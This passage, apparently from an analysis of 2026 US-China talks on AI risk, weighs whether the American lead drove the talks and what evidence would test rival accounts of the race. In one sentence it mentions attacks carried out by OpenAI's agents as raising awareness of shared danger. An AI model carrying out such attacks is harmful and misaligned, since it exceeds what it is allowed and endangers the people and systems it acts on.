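Observers disagree about what the American lead contributed to the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Chan also considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Berkowitz, by contrast, reads the September agreement as an acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor. The talks could therefore have resulted from either a comfortable lead or an uncomfortably small one.

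Too much else changed in 2026 to separate the two. Mythos and the attacks by OpenAI's agents made the shared danger more visible, while a trade truce gave both presidents a reason to get along. There is also only one pair of countries to observe, and the size of the lead is disputed.

An offer that included a real concession would provide better evidence than further talks about risk. If the United States offered to relax its chip controls in return for limits that inspectors could check, and China refused because it hoped to win, that would support Stafford and Trager's account of a close race. If China caught up and then matched an American slowdown, that would support Fudenberg and Koh.
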